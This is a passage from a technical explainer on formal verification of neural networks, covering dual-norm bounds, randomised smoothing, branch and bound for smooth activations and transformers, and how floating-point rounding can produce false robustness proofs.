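The norm with exponent p′ is the *dual norm*. For the ℓ∞ ball it is the ℓ1 norm, which gives the box formula used so far. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and for the ℓ1 ball the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient. Wang and colleagues' bound with split constraints likewise uses ‖a + Pβ‖ₚ′ in place of ‖a + Pβ‖₁. Every norm is convex, so the bound is still concave in β.

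On the two-neuron network, replace the box with the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, which is a disc. The coefficients of z₁ are (1, 1) and those of z₂ are (2, 1), so z₁ now ranges over ±√2 and z₂ over ±√5. The second neuron's upper line becomes 0.5z₂ + √5/2, and the bound is

f ≥ (α − 1)x₁ + (α − 0.5)x₂ + 0.632 ≥ 0.632 − √((α − 1)² + (α − 0.5)²).

At α = 0.75 this equals about 0.28, which proves the property without a split. The three common norms compare as follows, all with radius 1 and α = 0.75:

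| Ball | Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Lower bound on f | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (diamond) | ±1 | ±2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 (disc) | ±1.41 | ±2.24 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| ℓ∞ (box) | ±2 | ±3 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The true minimum is 0.75 in all three cases because it occurs at (1, 0), which every ball contains. Only the looseness of the bound differs. The disc gives a narrower range for z₂ than the box, which lowers the upper line by 0.38, and the final minimisation then loses 0.15 less.

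β works on the disc too. If the verifier splits on z₁ and keeps the old range for z₂, the branch z₁ ≤ 0 has a bound of −0.49 without β, well below the bound before the split. Adding βz₁ gives the expression above with β in place of α, so β = 0.75 restores the bound to 0.28. On the box, every β from 0.5 to 1 was equally good. On the disc there is a single best value, because the ℓ2 norm is curved where the ℓ1 norm has flat stretches.

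### Why the box became standard

The method is used with ℓ∞ perturbations partly because they form a box, which is defined by two linear constraints per input. Every subproblem is therefore an LP once the ReLUs are relaxed or split, and mixed-integer linear solvers can handle the whole problem. An ℓ2 ball adds a quadratic constraint, which those solvers can't express exactly. Wang and colleagues state their equivalence with the LP only for ℓ∞.

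Completeness doesn't depend on the LP. Any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1 is convex and bounded, so on a leaf with no unstable neurons, the best bound over β equals the true minimum. Linearity also doesn't explain why ℓ∞ is preferred over ℓ1, since linear constraints can describe the ℓ1 ball too.

Boxes are also practical because many operations on them produce another box. Cutting a box in half along a coordinate gives two boxes, whereas half an ℓ2 ball is not an ℓ2 ball. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Applying those limits to a box only shortens some of its sides, but an ℓ2 ball with its sides cut off no longer has the simple dual-norm formula. A verifier can ignore the limits and remain sound, but it then also checks impossible images.

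Attacks also led researchers to use ℓ∞ perturbations. The fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow and others, 2014) moves every input value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss, which is the best possible step for a linear function on a box. Mądry and colleagues' PGD repeats smaller steps of this kind, and their ℓ∞ tests became a common benchmark. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) called ℓ∞ robustness the most standard threat model for adversarial examples, usually with changes of 8 or 16 brightness steps.

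VNN-LIB, the language used to state properties in VNN-COMP, is also better suited to boxes. A typical query in its first version gives a lower and an upper limit for each input (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). The new version includes addition and multiplication, so an ℓ2 ball for a CIFAR-10 image could be written as a single inequality with 3,072 squares. The first version may have allowed this too. Roy and colleagues say that both versions have the same arithmetic operations, but Ladner and colleagues present nonlinear operations as an improvement in the second. In either version, a verifier would have to recognise the sum of squares as a ball before it could use the dual norm.

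### The same radius in different norms

A radius of 2/255 allows much larger perturbations in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. In d dimensions, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from its centre. With ε = 2/255, that distance is about 0.43 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and about 3.0 for a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers.

The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the CIFAR-10 box therefore has a radius of 0.43. This ball also contains images the box excludes, such as one in which only a single colour value changes, by 110 brightness steps. Its volume is about 10⁹⁶⁶ times that of the box. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the box has a radius of only 2/255, or 0.008. A proof for either norm implies one for the other, but the implied radius is much less useful.

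The proof on the disc is easy largely because the disc of radius 1 lies inside the box. A disc through the corners of the box has radius √2, and its best bound without splitting is −0.33, slightly worse than the box's.

The gap also appears in the final minimisation. The box formula subtracts 55 times as much as the ℓ2 formula with the same ε if a linear bound has coefficients of equal size on all 3,072 inputs, but the same amount if only one coefficient is nonzero.

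### Randomised smoothing

The main alternative for ℓ2 perturbations is *randomised smoothing*, which builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. A small shift of the input changes the frequencies only slightly, so the most frequent class stays the same if its lead is large enough.

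Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.12, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.28.

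The formula contains no weights, layers or activation functions, so it applies to networks far too large for branch and bound. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) presents smoothing as a response to the difficulty of scaling other guarantees to ImageNet. However, the guarantee is for the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for each answer. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the program has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite sample.

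Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ guarantee. On CIFAR-10, this shrinks the radius of 0.28 to about 0.005, or 1.3 brightness steps. Reaching two steps at the same noise level requires p_A to be about 0.99985. Even if the network classified every noisy copy correctly, it would take about 47,000 copies to establish such a probability with 99.9% confidence.

Blum and colleagues nevertheless got good results this way. They trained a 110-layer network with σ = 0.12 that classified 78.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack, and they certified 62.6% at ε = 2/255. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%. Beta-CROWN also verified at most 54.0% at this ε on the six small CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison with SDP-FO. Those networks were trained differently, so the figures don't compare the methods directly, but they do show that smoothing can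 still certify many images after the division by √d when d is 3,072 and ε is small.

For ε = 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is four times as large. Keeping p_A at 0.99985 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 0.48, almost half the full brightness range.

Blum and colleagues proved that no other kind of noise can avoid the factor √d if the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. The noise has to make an input and its perturbed version hard to tell apart, since otherwise some classifier would answer differently on the two. The box allows at least d/2 shifts of length about ε√d that are all at right angles to each other, and the noise must be wide enough to blur each of them. Its variance therefore has to grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. Gaussian noise followed by division by √d is close to the best possible. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized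 Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* reaches the same conclusion about Gaussian noise.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a limit, also of order 1/√d, for methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. It suggests that a method that collects more information about the network might do better. These results do not apply to Beta-CROWN, which uses every weight in the network.

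It is less clear how severe the limit is for real images. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, in proportion to √d. Certified accuracy at a given ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. This fits the theory, but it also means that doubling the noise barely reduced accuracy. Enlarging an image to 64 × 64 spreads each original pixel over four new ones, and a classifier can average the noise over them. A photograph with real detail at the higher resolution is less redundant, so the noise should reduce accuracy more.

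Even the ℓ2 guarantee may weaken in high dimensions. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the upper limit on smoothing's ℓ2 radius falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Cohen's formula contains no d, so the fall presumably comes from how much noise the base classifier can tolerate. Xia and colleagues split the image into two smaller ones with m and n values, where m + n = d, and smooth each separately. Their limit falls in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, which is 2.8 times 1/√d when the halves are equal.

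### Do attackers stay inside a ball?

All of these guarantees assume that the perturbation is small in some ℓp norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this assumption matches hardly any real security problem. They looked for a product or service whose attacker would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

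These cases show how much freedom attackers usually have. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright check, but viewers will accept obvious cropping or a film of a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original. Malware has to keep working, but it doesn't have to resemble any earlier program. An attacker could subtly alter a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but it would be easier to cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

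An ℓp ball is also a poor model of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any ℓp norm. At an edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixel values by the full brightness range, which is over 100 times the limit of 2/255.

Verification answers one complaint from Gilmer and colleagues, that stronger attacks had shown 18 proposed defences to be less robust than reported. But a proof doesn't help if it covers the wrong set of inputs, and making a classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs.

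The objection is strongest for images under attack, but a box need not represent an attacker. In the aircraft collision avoidance networks, the inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, and a box is the natural way to state a requirement that covers a given range of each. The ranges can differ in width, in which case the verifier multiplies each coefficient's absolute value by that input's own ε.

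### Other sets of inputs

For images, one remedy is to describe a more realistic change with a few numbers and use the box to bound those numbers instead of the pixels. For example, if only the brightness changes, and every pixel shifts by the same amount t, the image is x₀ + t(1, 1, …, 1). This is the output of a linear layer whose only input is t, so placing that layer in front of the network gives an ordinary verification problem.

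In the two-neuron network, both inputs become t, so z₁ = 2t and z₂ = 3t. With t between −1 and 1, the pre-activation ranges are the same as on the box, and the bound is

f ≥ 2αt − (1.5t + 1.5) + 1.75 = (2α − 1.5)t + 0.25.

At α = 0.75 the input cancels and the bound is 0.25, which proves the property without a split. These inputs form one diagonal of the box, and the bound over the whole box was −0.25. The verifier can also handle a much larger range for t than for independent pixel changes. With only one input, it can split the range of t itself if the first bound fails to prove the property.

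Contrast works the same way, since cx₀ + t is linear in c and t. Rotation is harder because the pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle and on interpolation between neighbouring pixels. A verifier needs linear bounds for each of these functions. α,β-CROWN can already bound trigonometric functions, according to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report.

A third possibility is a generator, a network trained to turn a few numbers into realistic images, for example of one street in different weather. The verifier would then check the generator and the classifier as one network. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues allow one query to refer to several networks, which previously had to be merged into one file. This should make such questions easier to state. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so how well it applies to real images depends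 on how realistic the generator's images are. None of these encodings helps with the knocked-over sign, because there is no short list of numbers to vary.

Another approach replaces the worst case with a probability. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether f(X) is positive with probability at least η when the input X is random with a known distribution. It splits on pre-activations as Beta-CROWN does, but in each subproblem it computes the probability that the linear lower bound on f is positive and the split constraints hold. The sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that f(X) is positive. The linear upper bound on f gives an upper bound in the same way, and the method keeps splitting until the lower bound reaches η or the upper bound falls below it.

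For the two-neuron network, the linear lower bound at α = 0.75 is −0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25, which is positive unless x₁ − x₂ is at least 1. The exception is a triangle at the corner (1, −1) with one eighth of the box's area. If the input is distributed uniformly over the box, f is therefore positive with probability at least 87.5%, which is enough for η = 0.85 without a split. The same calculation gives only 75% at α = 0.5 or α = 1, although all three values of α give the same worst-case bound of −0.25. For η = 0.99 the method has to split, and the split on z₂ that proved the property earlier raises the guaranteed probability to 100%.

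This calculation needs no β, because the split constraints are part of the event whose probability it computes. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the method replaces the exact constraint with linear bounds on the pre-activation. Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The probabilities are easy to compute when X is Gaussian, but other distributions may require numerical integration or sampling. In experiments that included MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks, BaB-prob consistently outperformed earlier probabilistic verification methods when the number of inputs was medium to high.

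A probabilistic guarantee suits sensor noise and other natural errors better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare inputs that fail. The result also depends on the input distribution. If the pixels vary independently, a random image from a 3,072-dimensional box almost never comes near any particular corner, so a network can pass with a very high η and still have a counterexample near that corner.

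## What is lost when the activations are not ReLU?

The ideas in Beta-CROWN carry over to networks with other activation functions, but with smooth activations the verifier is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer, however long it runs. Wang and colleagues list this as their first limitation, writing that branch and bound is still possible for activations that are not piecewise linear, but "it is difficult to guarantee completeness".

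### Where the method needs ReLU

Most of the method doesn't need ReLU, and the verifier remains sound without it. CROWN already handled sigmoid and tanh by enclosing them between straight lines, and a verifier can do the same for GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The β term comes from an inequality on the pre-activation, so it is valid for any activation function.

Only the completeness proof depends on ReLU's shape. It requires that a finite number of splits make every activation linear, so that the network is exactly linear on each leaf. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of the verifier PyRAT say that it supports sigmoid and softmax as well as ReLU, but they claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

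### Activations made of straight pieces

Several other common functions also consist of a few linear pieces. Leaky ReLU has a small positive slope, such as 0.1, for negative inputs instead of being flat. Hard tanh outputs z between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. Max-pooling, common in image networks, passes on the largest value in a small group. All of these can be written with ReLUs:

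leaky ReLU(z) = 0.1z + 0.9 ReLU(z)
hard tanh(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1
max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

A network built from these functions is therefore a ReLU network with some extra linear terms, and the completeness proof still applies. Finding the largest of four values takes three uses of the last formula. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* treats the absolute value similarly and gives the general rule of creating one linear case for each segment. Hard tanh has three segments, so N such neurons have up to 3ᴺ combinations of states instead of 2ᴺ.

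Rewriting an activation function in terms of ReLUs can loosen the bound before any splits. For hard tanh on the interval [−2, 2], relaxing its two ReLUs separately gives an upper bound of 1.25 at z = 1, whatever slope the verifier chooses. The line through (−2, −1) and (1, 1) is also an upper bound on the whole interval, and it equals hard tanh at z = 1, where the value is 1. Relaxing the function as a whole is therefore better, though both approaches are complete.

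### Why splitting never makes a smooth curve linear

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error completely. With a smooth function h, each piece is still curved after the split. Suppose the verifier approximates h on [l, u] by its chord, the straight line between the curve's endpoints. A standard result in numerical analysis gives the difference at any z in the interval:

h(z) − chord(z) = −½ h″(ξ)(z − l)(u − z), for some ξ between l and u.

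The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4 for an interval of width w. So the error is at most

max|h″| · w²/8.

The second derivative h″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Its largest absolute value is about 0.10 for sigmoid, 0.77 for tanh, 0.80 for GELU and 1 for sine. The table compares ReLU on [−1, 1] with tanh on [0, 2], cutting each interval into equal pieces and giving the error on the worst one:

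| Pieces | ReLU error | Tanh error | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Tanh starts with a smaller relaxation error than ReLU, and each halving of the input interval's width divides the upper bound on that error by four. But the error never reaches zero, because no part of the tanh curve is straight.

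### What a verifier can still decide

If the property holds with some slack, it can be proved despite a small relaxation error. For example, if the true minimum margin is 0.1, the proof is complete once splitting has reduced the total error in every subproblem below 0.1, because all the lower bounds are then positive.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 tanh neurons, each with an output weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and a pre-activation range of width 2. The total error before splitting is at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 3.85. To guarantee a total error below 0.1, the verifier has to cut each range into seven pieces, each no wider than about 0.32. That could produce up to 7¹⁰⁰ subproblems, or about 3 × 10⁸⁴, compared with about 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs. If a total error of up to 0.4 were acceptable, four pieces per neuron would be enough. This calculation assumes that no piece crosses zero, where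 tanh changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. Cutting at zero first ensures this. An actual search would usually discard most branches long before cutting every range this finely.

The argument also works for false properties. If the true minimum margin is −0.1, at least one subproblem has a bound of −0.1 or lower. The point that minimizes that subproblem's relaxation includes an actual input, and the network's margin at that input exceeds the bound by no more than the relaxation error. Once the error is below 0.1, the margin at that input is negative, so running the network on it confirms a counterexample.

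In deeper networks, later weights can amplify errors from earlier layers, but the total error still shrinks towards zero as the ranges get narrower. So with enough splits and near-optimal β, a verifier can decide any property whose minimum margin isn't exactly zero, and a margin of exactly zero is very unlikely in a trained network. In practice, the main drawback of smooth activations is longer verification time, especially for margins close to zero.

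### Splitting at points other than zero

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, which extends neuron splitting to smooth activations and to operations such as multiplication. It is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB divides a neuron's range [l, u] at a chosen point s, giving one subproblem with z ≤ s and another with z ≥ s.

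GenBaB enforces these splits with multipliers, as Beta-CROWN does. The term added to a lower bound is β(z − s) for z ≤ s and β(s − z) for z ≥ s. Only the constant differs from a split at zero, so the bound remains valid for the same reason.

The earlier two-neuron network, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂, shows what a different split point can do. Suppose a verifier splits z₁ at −1 and wants an upper bound on z₂ in the branch z₁ ≤ −1. Since z₁ + 1 is never positive there, subtracting β(z₁ + 1) cannot lower the expression:

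z₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ + 1) = (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ − β.

At β = 2 the right-hand side is −x₂ − 2, which is at most −1 on the box, and −1 is the exact maximum of z₂ in the branch. The split z₁ ≤ 0 had only lowered the upper bound on z₂ from 3 to 1.

The midpoint of a range is often not the best place to split it. On [0, 4], tanh bends mostly in the first half. Splitting at 2 leaves a chord error of 0.28 on the left and 0.01 on the right, whereas splitting at 1.2 leaves 0.12 and 0.08. GenBaB chooses split points in advance by trying many candidates for each possible range between −5 and 5 and storing those that give the tightest relaxation. For functions of one variable it uses steps of 0.01, and the table takes up 4 MB. A product has two factors, each with its own lower and upper bound, so even with steps of 0.1 the table takes up 800 MB. Shi and colleagues needed between 49 seconds and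 13 minutes to prepare the split points for a model, and a user can then reuse them for any number of properties.

GenBaB also has its own rule for choosing which neuron to split, called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. Splitting a neuron changes only the relaxations of the functions it feeds into. To quickly estimate the bound after a split, the verifier propagates the output bound back through those functions to get an expression Az + c, where z is the neuron's value. It then replaces z with a linear bound in terms of the network's input, saved from the first round of bound propagation, which skips all the layers in between. BaBSR instead stops early and ignores the remaining coefficients, which Shi and colleagues found too imprecise for many functions other than ReLU.

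### Results on smooth networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 1/255, with five minutes per image. They left out images that plain CROWN could verify, and those on which a PGD attack succeeded, and then took up to 100 of the rest. The results therefore measure performance on hard cases and are not verified accuracies. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, the number of images proved out of 100 was:

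| Activation | No splits | BaBSR, midpoint splits | New neuron choice | New neurons and split points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing better neurons helped far more than choosing better split points, except on the GELU network, where the two gains were similar. Sine benefited most from splitting. It bends more sharply than the other activations and rises and falls repeatedly, so a single pair of lines fits it badly over a wide range.

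The gains were smaller on wider networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB verified 24 images for sigmoid, 22 for sine and 39 for GELU, compared with 16, 4 and 27 without splitting. A larger ε can also nearly eliminate the benefit. On the GELU network in the table, splitting increased the number of verified images from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255.

Splitting also helps little when the initial bounds are very loose. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, it verified no additional images. Shi and colleagues think this may be because the network was not trained for robustness. On a CIFAR-10 residual network with GELU, adversarially trained at ε = 2/255, splitting increased the number of verified images from 24 to 74.

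Results were weaker for LSTMs, which read their input in steps and carry a memory from one step to the next. An LSTM multiplies sigmoid outputs by tanh outputs and by its stored values, so bounding errors come from these products as well as from the curves. On two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, GenBaB verified 20 and 14 of 100 images, up from 16 and 9. On an MNIST LSTM, the number verified rose from 82 to 84.

GenBaB did much better on a power-grid benchmark from VNN-COMP 2023, where a network plans the output of power plants from electricity demands. The properties are physical constraints that involve sine functions, products and squares. A PGD attack refuted one of the 23 properties, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

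### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, combine several operations that are hard to relax. They divide the input into tokens, which can be pieces of text or patches of an image, and use *attention* to pass information between them. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the standard formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

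The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, all computed from the tokens. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for how much one token should attend to another, and dₖ is the number of entries in each query. Softmax turns a row of scores s into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each eˢ by the sum of eˢ over the row. Attention then averages the values using these weights.

In an ordinary linear layer, the verifier multiplies a varying quantity by a fixed weight. In QKᵀ both factors vary with the input, so even the product needs a relaxation. If a lies in [a₁, a₂] and b in [b₁, b₂], then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0 and (a₂ − a)(b₂ − b) ≥ 0. Expanding these gives two linear lower bounds:

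ab ≥ b₁a + a₁b − a₁b₁,
ab ≥ b₂a + a₂b − a₂b₂.

GenBaB bounds a product from below with a weighted average of two lower bounds and tunes the weight by gradient ascent, as with the slope α for ReLU. If the factors' ranges have widths w and v, even the higher of the two bounds can be too low by wv/4. Halving one factor's range therefore only halves this error. With 1,000 tokens and 64 entries per query, a single attention head computes a million scores from 64 million products.

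Bounding the numerator and denominator of softmax separately causes a further loss. Suppose two scores each lie between −1 and 1, and their tokens have values 0 and 1. The softmax-weighted average is lowest when the first score is 1 and the second is −1, which gives 0.119. Dividing the smallest possible numerator by the largest possible denominator gives a lower bound of only 0.068, because it sets the second score to −1 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator.

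*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) solves this part exactly for given score ranges and coefficients on the values. The weighted average is smallest when as much weight as possible is shifted from the high values to the low ones. Each score is therefore at one end of its range, and the method only has to sort the values and find the best cut-off. But its bounds on the rest of the network are looser than those from direct CROWN propagation, so the paper combines the two approaches.

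### How large a transformer can be verified?

Shi and colleagues applied GenBaB to vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six attention heads per layer. These transformers also contain ordinary ReLU layers, so the researchers compared splitting only the ReLUs with splitting any nonlinear operation. The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 images proved:

| Layers, heads | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits | Upper limit |
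|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1, 6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2, 3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2, 6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs. Splitting inside attention and the other smooth operations verified only one or two more images on each network, so these results give little evidence of how well GenBaB would handle a transformer that uses GELU throughout.

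In a separate test on MNIST networks with a single attention layer, the results got worse as the networks grew. At ε = 0.02, GenBaB verified 450 of 500 images on the smallest network, where the upper limit was 463, and 232 on the largest, where the upper limit was 482.

It is unclear how large a transformer anyone had verified from input to output by 2026. Some recent work deals with much larger models but proves something narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out to certify findings about a model's internal workings, such as which token receives the most attention, for all inputs near a given one. It aims at models the size of BERT-tiny (two layers, about 4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (12 layers and about 124 million parameters in the smallest version).

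Some of these questions are easier than robustness. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can find the most-attended token by comparing scores, without relaxing softmax. The method also uses the fact that layer normalisation rescales a token's d numbers to have mean 0 and, apart from a tiny correction, variance 1. No normalised number can then exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value, however loose the earlier bounds are. This stops errors from growing without limit, but for BERT-tiny, where d is 128, it allows values up to 11.3, while typical values are around 1.

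*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes verified bounds for open-weight language models one layer at a time, on a laptop GPU with 16 GB of memory. Bounding each layer separately avoids carrying relaxation errors through the whole model, but it does not prove that the model's final output is robust.

More hardware can help with memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses two techniques from the training of large models to spread verification over several GPUs. This doesn't make the relaxations tighter, so even when a model fits in memory, its bounds can still be too loose to prove anything.

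### Language models

Most language models use smooth activations such as GELU or SiLU, and many apply the activation to the output of one linear layer and multiply the result by the output of another. Each of these products needs its own relaxation, in addition to the relaxations needed for attention. Replacing the activations with ReLU would reduce one source of error but leave the error from the products, softmax and normalisation.

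Text also fits poorly with the ℓ∞ ball. A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and a verifier can place a box around that list. A small box may contain no other token's embedding, in which case a proof for it doesn't cover changing a single word. A box large enough to contain several synonyms also contains many points that don't correspond to any text, and the verifier may fail because of one of those points.

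The alternative is to check actual substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five possible replacements, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. Bound propagation can cover them all at once by enclosing the six possible embeddings at each position in a box, but the boxes also contain the points in between.

Verification is also harder when a transformer generates text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* considers only encoders, which are used for tasks such as classifying a review as positive or negative. With two classes, the verifier has to bound only one margin. A model that generates text outputs one of tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and that token becomes part of the input to the next step. If the bounds leave two tokens possible at one step, the verifier has to follow both continuations or enclose them in a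 larger set, and the same can happen at every later step.

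## Can a "verified" result be wrong?

A "verified" result can be wrong even though the theorem behind Beta-CROWN is correct. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. Rounding can lift a computed bound above zero when the true bound is below it. The deployed network also rounds, often differently from the verifier, so it can misclassify an input inside the verified region. The verifier is also a large program and may have bugs.

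### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven decimal digits in the 32-bit format and about 16 in the 64-bit format. The effect of rounding is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three digits and rounds every sum to the nearest number it can store.

Suppose the margin is

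f = 1.01 − x₁ − 0.004(x₂ + x₃ + x₄),

with every input between −1 and 1. It is lowest when all the inputs are 1, where it equals 1.01 − 1.012 = −0.002, so the property is false. A verifier might compute this minimum by adding up the coefficients and subtracting the sum from 1.01. On the three-digit computer, 1 + 0.004 = 1.004 rounds to 1.00. The next two additions also leave the sum at 1.00, and the computed bound is 1.01 − 1.00 = 0.01. The verifier then reports a false property as proved.

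Rounding can also make the deployed network misclassify an input when the proof is correct. If 1.01 is replaced with 1.02 and 0.004 with 0.006, the true minimum is 0.002, so the property holds. A verifier that starts from 1.02 and subtracts one term at a time gets 0.02, 0.014, 0.008 and 0.002, without rounding. But if the deployed network adds up the subtracted terms first, the sum rounds to 1.01, then 1.02, then 1.03, so the network outputs −0.01 and misclassifies the input.

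| Margin | Exact minimum | Starting from the constant | Adding the other terms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| with 1.01 and 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.01 |
| with 1.02 and 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.01 |

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the exact network and *practically sound* if they hold for the network as it runs. When the network runs, the order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next.

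### How much does rounding matter?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this on the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They altered 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that the verifier could only just prove them robust, then ran the networks with five standard implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input inside the ℓ∞ ball that the network misclassified. With one implementation, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, they found such an input for half of the images.

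Loose bounds gave some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the altered versions, because its relaxation error was larger than their tiny margins. Beta-CROWN probably has less of this protection, since splitting removes relaxation error and the bound on a leaf can be exact. The altered images were deliberately made borderline, so 82 out of 320 is not an error rate for ordinary test images.

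Szász and colleagues considered a more hostile case, in which the person who supplies the network wants to mislead the verifier. They built MNIST classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of additions. On the same GPU and with the same library, one classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. A practically sound verifier would not have proved any image robust on these networks. None of the eight verifiers they tested met this standard on all the networks. β-CROWN, which they ran in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, passed on one of the three order-dependent networks and failed on the other two and on the precision-dependent one.

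An ordinary network is very unlikely to behave like this by accident. The result matters most to someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

### Safer arithmetic

The simplest precaution is to run the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic. Each rounding error is then about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit arithmetic, but each number takes twice the memory and the verifier runs much more slowly on many GPUs. False proofs become rarer but are still possible, and the deployed network may still run in 32 bits.

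*Outward rounding* rules out false proofs about the exact network. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding can only loosen the result. In the false example above, the sum of the coefficients would round up to 1.01, then 1.02, then 1.03, giving a valid bound of −0.02. Outward rounding takes extra computation and loosens the bounds. In the true example, the same order of additions gives −0.01, so the property stays unproved.

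DeepPoly already accounts for rounding in this way. In the VNN-COMP 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. α,β-CROWN's developers mention both 32-bit and 64-bit modes but make no such claim. PyRAT finished third that year, so careful rounding doesn't seem to make a verifier uncompetitive. But Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT.

Outward rounding alone doesn't guarantee that a proven bound holds for the deployed network. In the true example, a verifier that starts its sum from the constant proves the bound of 0.002 without any rounding, but a network that adds in a different order still outputs −0.01. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation would be practically sound if the network's order of operations, precision and rounding rules never varied and the verifier followed them exactly.

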